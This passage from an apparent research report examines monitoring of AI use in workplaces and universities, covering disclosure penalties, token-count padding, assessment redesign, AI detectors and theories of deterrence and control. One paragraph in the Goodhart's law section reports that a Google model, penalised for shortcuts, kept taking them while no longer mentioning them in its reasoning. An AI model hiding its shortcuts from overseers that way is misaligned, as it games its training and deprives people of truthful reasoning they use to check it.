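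The positive correlation with rule-breaking in the table is only partly independent support, because Siegel and colleagues included earlier work by Thiel's team among their 11 samples. Nearly all of those samples came from field studies, and all of them relied on employees' reports of their own or their colleagues' misconduct.

A field experiment, *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, found more mixed results. Monitoring improved the quality of people's work only when the incentives attached to it were harsh. It made them less punctual whatever the incentives and had no effect on theft; about 10 per cent of participants stole. The researchers think that workers were retaliating against an employer who distrusted them, a different explanation from a weakened sense of responsibility. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter specific acts, such as theft by restaurant workers, when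 getting caught has immediate consequences. An employer that blocks unapproved chatbots might therefore stop some data leaks but still lose goodwill, which its logs don't record.

### From keystrokes to prompts

None of these studies varied the monitoring of AI use. Gong and colleagues came closer with the Chinese medical-device company, but the monthly target changed there while the logging continued. The claim that a prompt log makes staff more stressed or less honest therefore rests on inference from other kinds of monitoring. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled date from 2009 or earlier, long before staff used AI chatbots.

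The inference is stronger for some records than for others. Ravid and colleagues rank monitoring thoughts and feelings, including the content of personal emails, as more invasive than tracking location, and tracking location as more invasive than measuring output. Counting the messages someone sends to Copilot is much like counting the calls they answer, but reading those messages is closer to reading their email. Few of the pooled studies examined monitoring that personal, so the evidence is weakest for the most intrusive use of a prompt log.

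Monitoring can't cause staff much stress until they find out about it. Call-centre workers know that the company records their calls, but many employees probably don't know that their company keeps their AI prompts. Employers therefore have a short-term reason not to tell them, but staff who learn about the log during a disciplinary case are likely to be angrier than those who knew from the start.

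### How many employees hide their AI use

The largest survey on this is University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). About 32,000 of them were employees. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* reports that 58 per cent of the employees said they intentionally used AI at work, and almost half admitted to using it inappropriately. In the main report, 57 per cent of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented AI-generated work as their own.

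Hiding AI use can be as mild as not mentioning that a chatbot tidied up an email, or as serious as passing off a generated market analysis as a week's research. The survey is also almost two years old. It came before some of the usage targets and rankings of 2026, which give employees a reason to make their AI use as visible as possible, at least to their managers.

One likely motive for hiding AI use is that it breaks a rule, but people also hesitate to disclose use that nobody has forbidden. In *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, an article for the Mexican business school EGADE, the researchers Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann write that recent surveys show most people think AI use should be disclosed, yet many are reluctant to disclose their own. Their experiments suggest that this reluctance is sensible.

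### The penalty for disclosing it

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged people or organisations that did or didn't disclose using AI. The participants included legal analysts, hiring managers and students, and the tasks ranged from writing routine emails to estimating tax refunds and designing advertisements. In every experiment, participants had less trust in those who disclosed using AI.

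*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20 per cent less. Trust still fell when people said that AI had only done the proofreading or that a person had checked the result, and it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It fell less among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but not among people who merely used AI a lot.

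In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine that they worked in a warehouse and to read a letter from the managing director dismissing a colleague. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a gap of 0.46 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that the one who hadn't seen ChatGPT mentioned trusted the director more.

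Those who saw the disclosure thought the director worked in a less typical way and was less committed and less authentic. Other people raised the same concerns when the researchers asked them about a hiring manager who used ChatGPT to shortlist candidates. One said that such colleagues would "seem like they were doing less work than everyone else".

A dismissal letter is an extreme case, because most people would expect a manager to take personal care over it. The participants also knew nothing else about the director, whereas a colleague of ten years has plenty of other evidence. The 13 earlier experiments covered a wider range of tasks, so the penalty is unlikely to be limited to sensitive letters, but its size in a real team is still a guess. The penalty may also shrink, because Schilke and Reimann expect less suspicion where AI use has become routine, and people who say nothing about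 their AI use will gain less from their silence once everyone assumes they used it too.

### The bind for employees

Employees lose other people's trust when they disclose AI use, but in the 2025 experiments trust fell furthest when someone else revealed it, for instance after running a detector. Suppose that disclosure would lower a client's trust in a designer by 20 points and exposure would lower it by 30. If trust were all that mattered, the designer would do better to stay silent unless the chance of exposure was above two-thirds. A rule that asks staff to disclose AI use therefore works against their interests if nobody checks, and students suspect the same of the declarations their universities ask for.

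Without checks, the rule also penalises people who disclose their AI use, while colleagues who keep quiet about theirs look more diligent. Schilke and Reimann recognise this and say that compulsory disclosure needs robust enforcement. In the EGADE article, they suggest AI detectors as one way to enforce it.

Detectors are a poor way to check staff's declarations of AI use, because they can't reliably tell a report that a chatbot wrote from one it only corrected. A false positive would be especially unfair, because someone who had never used AI would suffer the penalty for being exposed as a user. Logs from the company's own chatbot are better evidence, but checking them against every declaration would mean reading far more prompts than security requires.

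Making AI use normal seems more promising. The 2026 study suggests presenting it as a typical part of the job, showing the effort that went into the work and making clear that a person is responsible for the result. A team could agree, for example, that everyone may use AI for first drafts and that whoever sends a document is responsible for every figure in it, which would make individual declarations matter less. Nobody has shown that this removes the penalty. Reassuring wording alone did not remove it in the experiments, which gives some reason for caution.

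### Padding the count

At companies that reward AI use, staff are instead tempted to appear to use more of it than they need, which the press calls "tokenmaxxing". Munis (2026) reports that Meta's leaderboard was named "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude, and that its titles included "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard".

Amazon is the better-documented case of padding. The Decoder reports that the company set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week and began tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards. Amazon also gave staff MeshClaw, a tool for building agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Some employees said colleagues used MeshClaw to pad their token counts, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). These accounts come from a few unnamed people who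 spoke to the Financial Times, so they don't show how common the practice was.

Amazon disputes that it encouraged any of this. A spokesperson said that a group of employees had created the leaderboard, KiroRank, as an informal tracker, and that it "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake", according to *Amazon Shuts Down AI Leaderboard After Employee 'Tokenmaxxing'* (2026). Officially, the counts did not affect performance reviews, but one employee told the Financial Times that "Managers are looking at it." These could both be true. A manager who has seen the ranking will find it hard to ignore when reviewing staff, and an employee who suspects this has a reason to pad the count whatever the policy says. Fortune (2026) noted in May that it wasn't clear whether a high count earned Amazon employees much more than "brownie points".

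The Chinese company's records are stronger evidence of padding than the Amazon reports, because Gong and colleagues could read the queries. The two cases suggest that people will pad a count of their AI use to avoid a fine or just to look good, although the Amazon reports can't show how much of the activity was useless.

The Chinese staff had to enter their queries themselves, so padding their use to meet the target took up their time. If an employer ranks staff by tokens instead, an agent can use up tokens while the employee does something else, so the padding wastes the company's money.

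Useful work also consumes tokens, so heavy spending doesn't prove that employees are padding their usage. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and capped employees' token spending in June, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune links this to tokenmaxxing, but Uber's engineers may have found a lot of useful work for the tools. At Amazon, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." An employee who ran pointless agents in spring to look enthusiastic could be judged wasteful by summer for the same token count.

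## Can assessment be redesigned so that less monitoring is needed?

Universities can drop much of their monitoring if they supervise a few important pieces of work and stop investigating how students did the rest. But supervision takes staff time, and every format suits some students better than others. Strong evidence shows that unsupervised work no longer proves what a student knows, but there have been few trials of the alternatives, and most were small.

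### Changing the rules or changing the task

Suppose a teacher wants students to plan an essay with a chatbot but write it themselves. The teacher can say so in the instructions, or let students plan at home and then have them write in a supervised room. In *Talk is cheap* (2025), Thomas Corbin, Phillip Dawson and Danny Liu, who work at Australian universities, call the instruction a discursive change, because it alters only what the teacher tells students, and the supervised room a structural change, because it alters how students have to do the task. An instruction works only if students understand and choose to follow it, or if someone can catch those who don't.

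The AI Assessment Scale is a set of labels that tell students how much AI a task allows. According to Canterbury Christ Church University's *The AIAS 2024* (2024), level 1 bans AI and puts the assessment in a controlled environment, which enforces the ban. Level 2 allows AI for brainstorming, outlining and early research, after which students should develop the ideas independently. If a student keeps using the chatbot while drafting, the teacher sees only the finished essay, and a detector can't show which stages of the work the chatbot did.

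Instructions still have some effect. In the Edinburgh Napier survey, two-thirds of students who used AI said they would obey a ban. But if the ban can't be enforced, those students are at a disadvantage to the ones who ignore it. A redesigned task also needs enforcement, since someone has to supervise the room, but supervising everyone for an hour or two avoids having to investigate individual students months later.

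### The two-lane model

The best-known structural scheme is the University of Sydney's, which Liu helped to design. It divides assessments into two "lanes". Secure assessments (lane 1) are supervised and certify that students have learned what the degree requires. In open assessments (lane 2), students may use AI and teachers can't restrict it. The framework was nearing the end of its first semester in late October 2025, according to the University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025).

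Sydney has never given its teachers AI detectors. It argues that neither software nor markers can reliably recognise AI writing, and cites a University of Reading experiment in which researchers secretly submitted AI-written exam answers. Sydney's case against the software has weakened, because the leading detectors now rarely flag writing done without AI. But detectors still can't show whether a student understood the work, which the secure lane is meant to check.

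Markers in the open lane judge the work by its quality. If bland prose is a fault in the discipline, the marking criteria can penalise it, whether a student or an AI wrote it. Students must acknowledge any AI they used and briefly describe how they used it, but teachers should not make them declare that they used none. Nobody can reliably enforce the acknowledgement requirement, but students gain little by breaking it when AI is allowed.

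The scheme depends heavily on how a course combines its marks. If an open assignment counts for 60 per cent and a supervised exam for 40, a student who uses a chatbot to get 75 per cent on the assignment already has 45 of the 100 marks. With a pass mark of 50, the student needs only 5 of the exam's 40 marks. The course could require students to pass the exam separately, or give open work very little weight, but students may then put less effort into the open work.

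Two lanes are also easier to explain than a different AI rule for every task. HEPI's *AI, assessment and belonging* (2026) argues that students become anxious or disengage when expectations are unclear, and that universities need better assessment design more than better detection software. It predicts that a mixture of AI-free and AI-supported assessment will become normal. The University of Bath in England already has a two-lane model. According to the Office for Students, its assessments are either held in a closed, AI-free environment or designed on the assumption that students will use AI.

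Australia's regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), advised universities in its 2023 guidance, *Assessment reform for the age of artificial intelligence*, to base their judgements of students on several kinds of assessment. *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025) described how a university could organise this, by planning secure assessments across a whole degree, putting at least one in every course, or combining the two approaches.

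Planning secure assessments across a whole degree takes less supervision than including one in every course, but departments have to agree on who tests what. A student who has learned little may also pass several courses before a secure assessment reveals the problem. A secure task in every course finds it sooner but costs more.

### The English regulator's research

The Office for Students and Advance HE did research between June and September 2026, mostly at English institutions, through an online survey and round tables, workshops and interviews with more than 300 staff and students. Their report found that detection tools don't reliably identify AI use, that universities usually can't tell for certain whether a student followed their AI policy, and that students are often unclear about what the policy allows. The Office for Students concludes that assessments designed to prevent AI use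 will often be the most effective, because they give high confidence that students are showing their own knowledge.

Some students felt pressure to use AI even when they doubted it would help them learn, because it saved time or seemed the most reliable way to get a good grade. Many were frustrated that their institutions seemed unable to tell human work from AI work. But most students thought they would need AI skills after university, so they would probably not welcome a return to exams alone.

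The research collected opinions and did not test any form of assessment, so it is good evidence that universities across England share the problem but much weaker evidence that a particular solution works. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector*, found its conclusions "fairly obvious". She points out that most institutions are attempting this with little money and no plan to follow, and would benefit more from advice on how to do it than on what to do.

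The Office for Students, as regulator, can put pressure on universities. Its *Regulatory framework* requires them to ensure that "each assessment is valid and reliable". That condition predates ChatGPT, but the regulator has now explained how it applies to AI. Participants had asked for this explanation, according to its *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026).

According to Times Higher Education, the guidance urges universities to consider in-person and closed-book exams. The regulator also suggests presentations, performances and practical assessments, and accepts tasks that include AI if universities design them carefully. Rust (2026), in *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, argues that universities can protect the integrity of assessment without scrapping coursework. A provost quoted in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams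 'the worst thing we could do'* (2026) objects that "going analogue" tests students' skills poorly.

### Supervised writing

In-person, invigilated exams are still the most secure option for written work. Imperial College London's *GenAI Assessment Stress Testing* compared different kinds of assessment and found that AI tools could at least partly complete every task outside such exams. The quality of the results varied, but the chatbots tested are now old, and current ones would presumably do better.

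Supervision also takes little staff time per student, because one person can watch dozens of them. But an exam shows only what someone can do in a couple of hours, usually without sources. Exams can fairly test whether a student can solve an equation or explain a theory, but they are a poor way to test whether a student can find evidence over several weeks, abandon a bad argument and build a better one.

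A university could keep the long essay and add a short supervised test on it. Students would write the essay at home, with or without AI, then spend an hour in a hall answering questions about their own argument and sources. A student who worked out the argument but used a chatbot for the wording should do well. A student who submitted a chatbot's essay could still prepare by studying it, but would learn something by doing so.

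Some students do worse in exams because they write slowly, work in a second language or panic under time pressure. Extra time, a keyboard or a separate room can help. AI-free conditions can also remove support that disabled students rely on. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026) found disabled students using AI for help with thinking and organising, which they said their universities did not provide. A university that bans AI in secure tasks may therefore have to offer some of that support in another way.

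Exam halls are also becoming less secure. Smart glasses can show students a chatbot's answer while they appear to be reading the question. Times Higher Education's *'Checkmate' looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) covers a case in New Zealand that one expert called "the tip of the iceberg". The expert also warned that banning the glasses would not solve the problem. One case doesn't show how common this is, but invigilators may have to check students' glasses.

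### Oral examination

Business schools are bringing back oral examinations, or vivas, according to Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026). The usual objection is staff time. Examining 200 students for 15 minutes each takes 50 hours. Allowing five minutes after each student to write up the mark brings the total to about 67 hours, or eleven days for one examiner working six hours a day. A second examiner doubles the staff time to 133 hours.

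That is more feasible than it sounds, because marking essays also takes many hours. The University of Melbourne tutor who spoke to Farrago said that markers are paid for 30 minutes per essay, which comes to 100 hours for 200 students. The next table compares several options for the same class, and its ten-minute figures are assumptions.

| Task for 200 students | Time per student | Total staff hours |
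|---|---|---|
| Marking an essay | 30 minutes | 100 |
| Oral with one examiner | 20 minutes | 67 |
| Oral with two examiners | 20 minutes from each | 133 |
| One-hour supervised test on the essay, with five invigilators | 10 minutes of marking | 38 |
| Three discussions of drafts | 10 minutes each | 100 |

Replacing an essay with an oral exam could therefore save time, but adding an oral exam after the essay raises the total from 100 hours to 167. The table also leaves out timetabling, training examiners, and writing enough different questions that the last students can't learn them from the first.

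A department could save staff time by examining only some students. If it picked one in five at random in each course, the 40 orals would take about 13 hours. Over eight courses, a student would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one oral, which might give everyone a reason to understand what they submit. The orals wouldn't show whether the students who were never picked understood their work. The system would also be fair only if the choice were random, because choosing students who seemed suspicious would bring back the problem of accusations.

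*Oral versus written assessments* (Huxham, Campbell and Westwood, 2012) is one of the few trials to compare oral and written tests directly. The researchers randomly assigned 99 biology students to answer the same questions either aloud or in writing. The oral group earned clearly higher marks. Students tended to be more nervous about oral tests, though many thought them more useful. The researchers found no sign that oral tests disadvantaged particular groups, but with 99 students they could easily have missed an effect on a small group, such as students with a speech disability.

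The higher marks are hard to interpret. An examiner can rephrase a question that a student has misunderstood, and so discover knowledge that wouldn't have shown up in a written paper. But the examiner can't mark anonymously, and may be kinder to a student sitting across the table.

Oral assessment can also be biased towards fluent speakers. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence* (Hurst, 2026) argues that universities will penalise students who stammer if they mark fluency rather than understanding. Wright and Ji (2026), in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, worry that universities will reward students who already speak well without teaching the others to. Goldbach objects that orals favour quick thinkers over people who think slowly and write well. His company sells software for documenting the writing process, so it would benefit if universities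 kept the essay.

Better marking criteria would help with fluency, but may not be enough for a student with severe anxiety. In *University of Bristol v Abrahart* (2024), the High Court in England upheld a finding that the university had discriminated against Natasha Abrahart, a physics student with social anxiety, by failing to adjust its oral assessments. She had died by suicide in 2018, on the day she was due to take part in an assessed presentation. The courts distinguished what a student has to know from the method of testing it, and universities may have to adjust the method. A university that replaces essays with vivas therefore needs an alternative for students who can't do vivas.

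### Orals conducted by AI

An AI examiner would remove most of the staff time that oral exams require. Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos tried this at New York University's business school in late 2025. A voice program questioned 36 students for an average of 25 minutes each about their projects and about cases from the course. Three language models then graded the transcripts. The exams cost about $15 in computing, or 42 cents per student.

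In a survey afterwards, 70 per cent of the students agreed that the exam tested their real understanding, but 83 per cent found it more stressful than a written exam and only 13 per cent preferred the format. Some of the stress came from faults that should be easy to fix, such as the program asking several questions at once or rewording a question when a student asked to hear it again.

The trial shows that AI can conduct an oral exam very cheaply, but a class of 36 is too small to show that the grades are fair. The three models can give matching grades and still share a bias against hesitant speakers or strong accents. Teachers would have to check a sample of the recordings and hear appeals, which would reduce the savings. A student who takes the exam alone at home can have another chatbot listen to the questions and suggest answers, so a secure AI oral still needs a supervised room.

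### Drafts and discussion

Teachers can also collect an essay in stages, such as a plan, a draft and a final version, and discuss each stage with the student. Goldbach wants universities to make drafting part of the assessment and says that a paraphrasing tool can't fake the way an argument develops over several weeks. That is true of a tool that only rewords finished text, but a student can ask a chatbot for a confused first draft and then a better one. The University of Sydney points out that common AI tools can easily generate revision histories as well as drafts.

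A discussion with the student is therefore better evidence than the drafts. A teacher can ask why a student dropped a source or what would change their mind, and a student who did the thinking should have something to say. Dickinson and Marshall (2026) argue in *An accountability moment is what makes AI work for learning* that students are behaving rationally in a system that no longer gives them an incentive to learn. They want students to have to account for their work at some point. Wonkhe's research found that some students were submitting work they couldn't fully explain, which even a short conversation might reveal.

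Three ten-minute discussions with each of 200 students would take as long as marking all their essays. But unlike a viva at the end, the discussions also give students advice while they can still use it. They suit seminars and dissertations, where teachers already hold such meetings, much better than a first-year lecture course.

The discussions can become a form of monitoring if the teacher uses them to look for signs of AI. If every student has a discussion and it carries marks, the teacher can ask a student hard questions without suspecting them of anything. Sydney says the instructions must state clearly when students have to submit drafts.

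### Tasks that allow AI

In Imperial College London's *Programming assessment using AI*, master's students ask ChatGPT for code to solve the Lorenz system, three equations known for chaotic behaviour. They criticise the result, improve it with better prompts and explain what the AI got wrong. University of Windsor's *Generative AI and assessment* suggests having students critique or grade an AI-written essay. Tasks like these let students practise judging a chatbot's work, which many graduates will have to do in their jobs. They also give the teacher no reason to look for forbidden AI use.

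Allowing AI doesn't make the task a valid test of the student, though, because a chatbot can also criticise the code, improve it and write a thoughtful reflection on the limits of chatbots. Students who do the task properly may learn a great deal, but the mark doesn't show which students did the work themselves.

A supervised version would give stronger evidence. The teacher could give everyone the same flawed AI answer and an hour to find the mistakes without help, or let everyone use the same AI tool and watch how they use it. Using the same tool would also reduce the advantage of students who can pay for a better model. Marking would take about as long as for an ordinary exam, but the teacher would have to replace the flawed answers often because new models stop making the old mistakes.

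### After the detector

More universities now do without AI detectors. Australian Catholic University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025, and Vanderbilt, Waterloo, Curtin and Washington State have also stopped using it. Indiana University's Kelley School of Business does not approve detection tools because it considers them "highly unreliable", according to Goldbach. Chopra (2026) describes the move away from detectors as a wider American trend in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors*.

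A cancelled Turnitin contract doesn't by itself show that a university rejects AI detection. In Times Higher Education's *Turnitin chief* (2026), Turnitin's chief executive, Chris Caren, admits that the company poorly communicated changes to how it uses student data. He also says that some universities that are short of money are using this as an excuse not to renew, though he has an interest in blaming budgets.

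What replaced the detector is often less clear. Curtin kept Turnitin's older function, which matches passages against sources. Sydney has the fullest alternative to detection, although it had no detector to switch off. If a university removes the software but keeps setting the same unsupervised essays, teachers have only their own judgement to rely on. Training them to spot AI may make that judgement worse, because The Open University found that such training can increase false positives. The university recommends setting tasks that chatbots find harder to replicate and helping staff to strengthen students' study skills. Those tasks may only work for a short time, because the next year's chatbots may be able to do them easily.

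### Large classes, online degrees and privacy

Universities can assess large classes securely more easily if they do it at a few points in the degree rather than in every course. If 200 students each took 24 courses with a 20-minute oral in every one, and one examiner ran each oral, the orals would take about 1,600 hours of examiners' time. Holding orals in only six of those courses would take 400. The department would then have to accept that marks in the other 18 courses are weak evidence of what a student can do unaided.

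Assessment is harder to redesign for online degrees. A student who lives hundreds of miles from campus can travel to a test centre, sit a proctored exam at home or take an oral exam by video. Travel excludes some of the carers, disabled people and full-time workers whom online degrees are meant to serve. Remote proctoring brings back webcam monitoring in the student's home, with its false alarms. A video oral is less intrusive, but the examiner can't see whether a chatbot is displaying answers beside the camera. An online university may have to pay for local test centres or accept less certainty that students' work is their own.

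Supervision is a form of surveillance, but a fairly limited one. An invigilator watches everyone in the same way, for a known period, and normally keeps no recording. A writing record, by contrast, covers every evening a student spent on an essay, and a detector can put them under suspicion weeks later. The difference shrinks if exam halls need body searches and signal blockers, or if universities respond to AI by supervising far more of a degree than before. Secure assessment reduces monitoring only if teachers stop policing the open work.

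### The same choice at work

Employers can make a similar change more easily, because they mostly need good work and seldom need proof that a person did it unaided. To enforce a ban on pasting client data into public chatbots, an employer has to watch what staff type. Providing an approved tool that keeps the data under the company's control removes most of the reason to break the rule. Some monitoring remains, since approved tools keep logs too, but the employer has less reason to read them.

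The employer can then hold people responsible for the result, however they made it. Courts already treat lawyers this way. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool for assistance is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. The fault could be established without an AI detector because the cited cases did not exist.

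This works best when someone can check the result. A manager can test a spreadsheet against the accounts, but may not discover for years that a strategy paper was shallow. It also doesn't show whether a trainee is learning the job. A law firm that wants to know whether a new associate can spot a bad contract clause without help has the same problem as a university, and will have to watch the associate review a contract.

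## Do general theories of monitoring fit this record?

Economists and psychologists studied monitoring in courts, call centres and laboratories long before ChatGPT. Four of their theories apply to AI detectors and workplace logs, though some fit better than others. Deterrence theory explains why a detector can deter careless AI users but has little effect on careful ones. Goodhart's law explains why people game scores and prompt counts. The claim that control itself makes people work less holds only under certain conditions, and research on fair procedures suggests some of those conditions.

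### Deterrence when the checks make mistakes

Consider a student who could let a chatbot write an essay that is supposed to be the student's own work. If the student uses the chatbot, the university imposes a penalty with probability $p$. If the student doesn't, the university may still impose it by mistake, with probability $q$. For a penalty of size $F$, cheating costs the student $pF$ on average and honesty costs $qF$, so the threat gives the student a reason to comply worth

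$$(p - q)F$$

A student who thinks only in averages will comply if this is more than the chatbot is worth to them.

Suppose every flag leads to the penalty, and the detector flags 90 per cent of AI-written essays and 1 per cent of human-written ones. Then $p - q$ is 0.89. If using the chatbot would gain the student 5 marks, a penalty of about 5.6 marks is enough to deter them.

The threat almost disappears for students who hide their AI use. Karr and colleagues found that two leading detectors missed about 96 per cent or more of text reworked to avoid detection, which puts $p$ at about 0.04 and $p - q$ at 0.03. The same penalty then gives these students about a thirtieth as much reason to comply. Deterring them would take a penalty of about 167 marks, which is more than an essay marked out of 100 can lose. Under that penalty, an honest student would also lose an average of 1.7 marks per essay.

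The incentive can turn negative. The detectors that Liang and colleagues tested in 2023 flagged 61 per cent of the original TOEFL essays, but only 12 per cent after ChatGPT had improved the vocabulary. With $p$ at 0.12 and $q$ at 0.61, a university that punished every flag would have given those writers a good reason to use ChatGPT. The leading detectors now make far fewer mistakes, but the incentive is still negative for any student who knows how to evade a detector and whose own writing it flags more than 4 per cent of the time.

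This reasoning comes from the economics of law. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, trace it from Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, through Harris, who added wrongful convictions in 1970, to Ivan Png, who modelled both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals in 1986. Png found that convicting one more innocent person weakens deterrence exactly as much as acquitting one more guilty one. Acquitting the guilty lowers the expected punishment for crime, while convicting the innocent makes honesty less of a protection against punishment.

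The two errors count equally in principle, but with today's detectors, catching more evaders would raise $p - q$ far more than eliminating false flags. Cutting false flags from 1 per cent to zero would raise $p - q$ for evaders from 0.03 to 0.04, while catching half of the evaders would raise it to 0.49. The case for avoiding false flags therefore has to rest mostly on the other harm they do. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in their survey of the field, *law, public enforcement of*, describe two kinds besides the injustice itself. Mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in worthwhile activities, and people take excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly found at fault. Students seem to respond in both ways, as some avoid AI uses that their teacher allows and others avoid perfectly good words.

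Rizzolli and Stanca tested the theory on 48 students in Milan. Each had €10 and could take another €10 from a stranger, at the risk of a €10 fine. The researchers told them how often the system would fine thieves and honest people.

| Thieves fined | Honest people fined | $p - q$ | Students who stole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 29% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 81% |
| 75% | 25% | 0.5 | 77% |
| 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 87% |

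Theft rose steeply whenever $p - q$ fell to 0.5, whichever mistake caused the fall. In a second experiment with new students, 92 per cent stole when half of the honest people were fined, compared with 75 per cent when half of the thieves were let go. Rizzolli and Stanca attribute the difference to risk aversion, because a fined honest student was left with nothing. The difference almost vanished when they adjusted the starting sums to allow for that.

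The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect the formula predicts than for its size. The fine only equalled the sum stolen, so any error made theft profitable on average, and detectors wrongly flag far less than 50 per cent of honest work. The students in the experiment also knew the odds, which students normally have to guess, and a detector can deter someone who overestimates it. The economist Isaac Ehrlich objected in 1982 that even a wrongful conviction may deter if onlookers assume the person was guilty. By the same logic, one false accusation could frighten a whole class into compliance, at least until the class learns that it was false.

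The record broadly fits the theories. Copying fell further where plagiarism software came with penalties, and Tabach's warning, which carried no penalty, had little effect. The same split between careless and careful users is extreme in workplace logs. On a company laptop, $p$ may be close to 1 and $q$ close to 0, which is about the best case for deterrence, but on the employee's own phone $p$ is close to 0.

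### Effort moves to what is measured

The economist Charles Goodhart warned that a regularity in data is likely to break down once someone tries to use it for control (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary for researchers).

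A detector relies on the regularity that human essays get low scores. Suppose 100 students write their own essays and 100 submit a chatbot's, and the detector flags one of the first group and 90 of the second. Of the 109 essays it doesn't flag, 91 per cent are human. Now suppose that 60 of the 90 flagged AI users check their essays in advance and edit them until the score drops. The detector then passes 169 essays, of which only 59 per cent are human, but 30 of its 31 flags are still right. Gaming therefore makes a low score weak evidence of human writing long before it makes a flag weak evidence of AI use. A teacher can keep catching real AI use and believe the detector is working, even though the students it catches are increasingly those who didn't think to check their essays first.

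A related model in economics deals with the work that nobody measures, rather than the measure itself, which is the subject of Goodhart's law. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The more the employer pays for the measured tasks, the more the employee neglects the rest. Their standard example is a teacher paid by test results, who has less reason to spend time on curiosity or creative thinking. Paying for results can therefore do harm even when the measure is accurate, if the rest of the job matters more. This can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has good, objective measures of output and staff respond strongly to incentives.

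This closely fits what happened at the Chinese medical-device company. When it halved its target for AI queries, the queries that disappeared were mostly padding, and sales per salesperson rose. The case was worse than the model in one respect, because the model assumes that the measured task is worth something to the employer, and asking the same question twice is worth nothing.

The model fits student essays less well. Moorhouse and Jia reported that students who revise to lower an AI score have less time for the argument. But the teacher still marks the argument, so students still have a reason to work on it. The model fits the two-lane approach to assessment better, since it predicts that students will neglect open work that carries few marks.

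Google described a similar shift in an AI model in October 2026. During training, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning, which people can read to check what the model is doing. The model then mentioned shortcuts less often and more often took them without mentioning them. A university that punishes students for honestly declaring AI use can likewise expect fewer declarations and more undeclared use. The comparison is limited, because training changes the model directly, whereas a student hears about a penalty and decides what to do. Nothing in Google's result suggests that the model resented the penalty, but the next theory is about resentment.

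### The hidden costs of control

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports an experiment in which one player, the agent, had 120 units of play money and could give some to another, the principal, who received two units for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could set a minimum. A selfish agent would give the minimum if there was one and nothing if there wasn't, so a principal facing selfish agents should always earn more by setting one.

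In the version with a minimum of 10, the 72 agents gave an average of 23 units when the principal let them choose freely and 17.5 when the principal imposed the minimum. Principals who imposed it therefore received 35 units, and those who didn't would have received 46. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

Later researchers have had trouble repeating part of this result. Kessler and Leider (2014), in *Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control*, separate the claim that some people give less when controlled from the claim that they give so much less that the principal ends up worse off. Most replications confirm the first claim, but several failed to find the second. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the result of four repetitions by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues as "mixed" for much this reason.

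Hagemann's 2007 replication, one of the supposed failures, is less damaging than it looks. It found a drop of 5.3 units, almost the same as the original 5.5, but with only 30 agents in each group it couldn't rule out chance. Other results seem to depend on the setting. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) reviews research in which fewer people cut their effort online than in a laboratory, and in which the hidden costs vanished when people saw the monitoring as legitimate.

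Kessler and Leider's results suggest that control leaves whoever imposes it worse off only if it is weak and people would have done a lot without it. An AI detector can come close to meeting both conditions. It is weak against anyone who evades it, and two-thirds of the students who used AI in the Edinburgh Napier survey said they would obey a ban anyway. But nobody has shown that students put less into their essays because they felt insulted by being checked with a detector. The evidence on students is mostly about fear and evasion, which deterrence theory can explain without assuming that students resent being monitored.

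Ordinary workplaces provide better evidence. *Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a German bakery chain with 145 shops and many checklists, some of which covered whether staff had smiled at customers. In a random half of its shops, the chain removed two checklists that staff considered a waste of time. Sales in those shops rose by 2.7 per cent, with no increase in losses from theft and food waste and no drop in undercover shoppers' scores. Staff reported more trust and commitment, and the researchers don't think the saved time explains the gain in sales.

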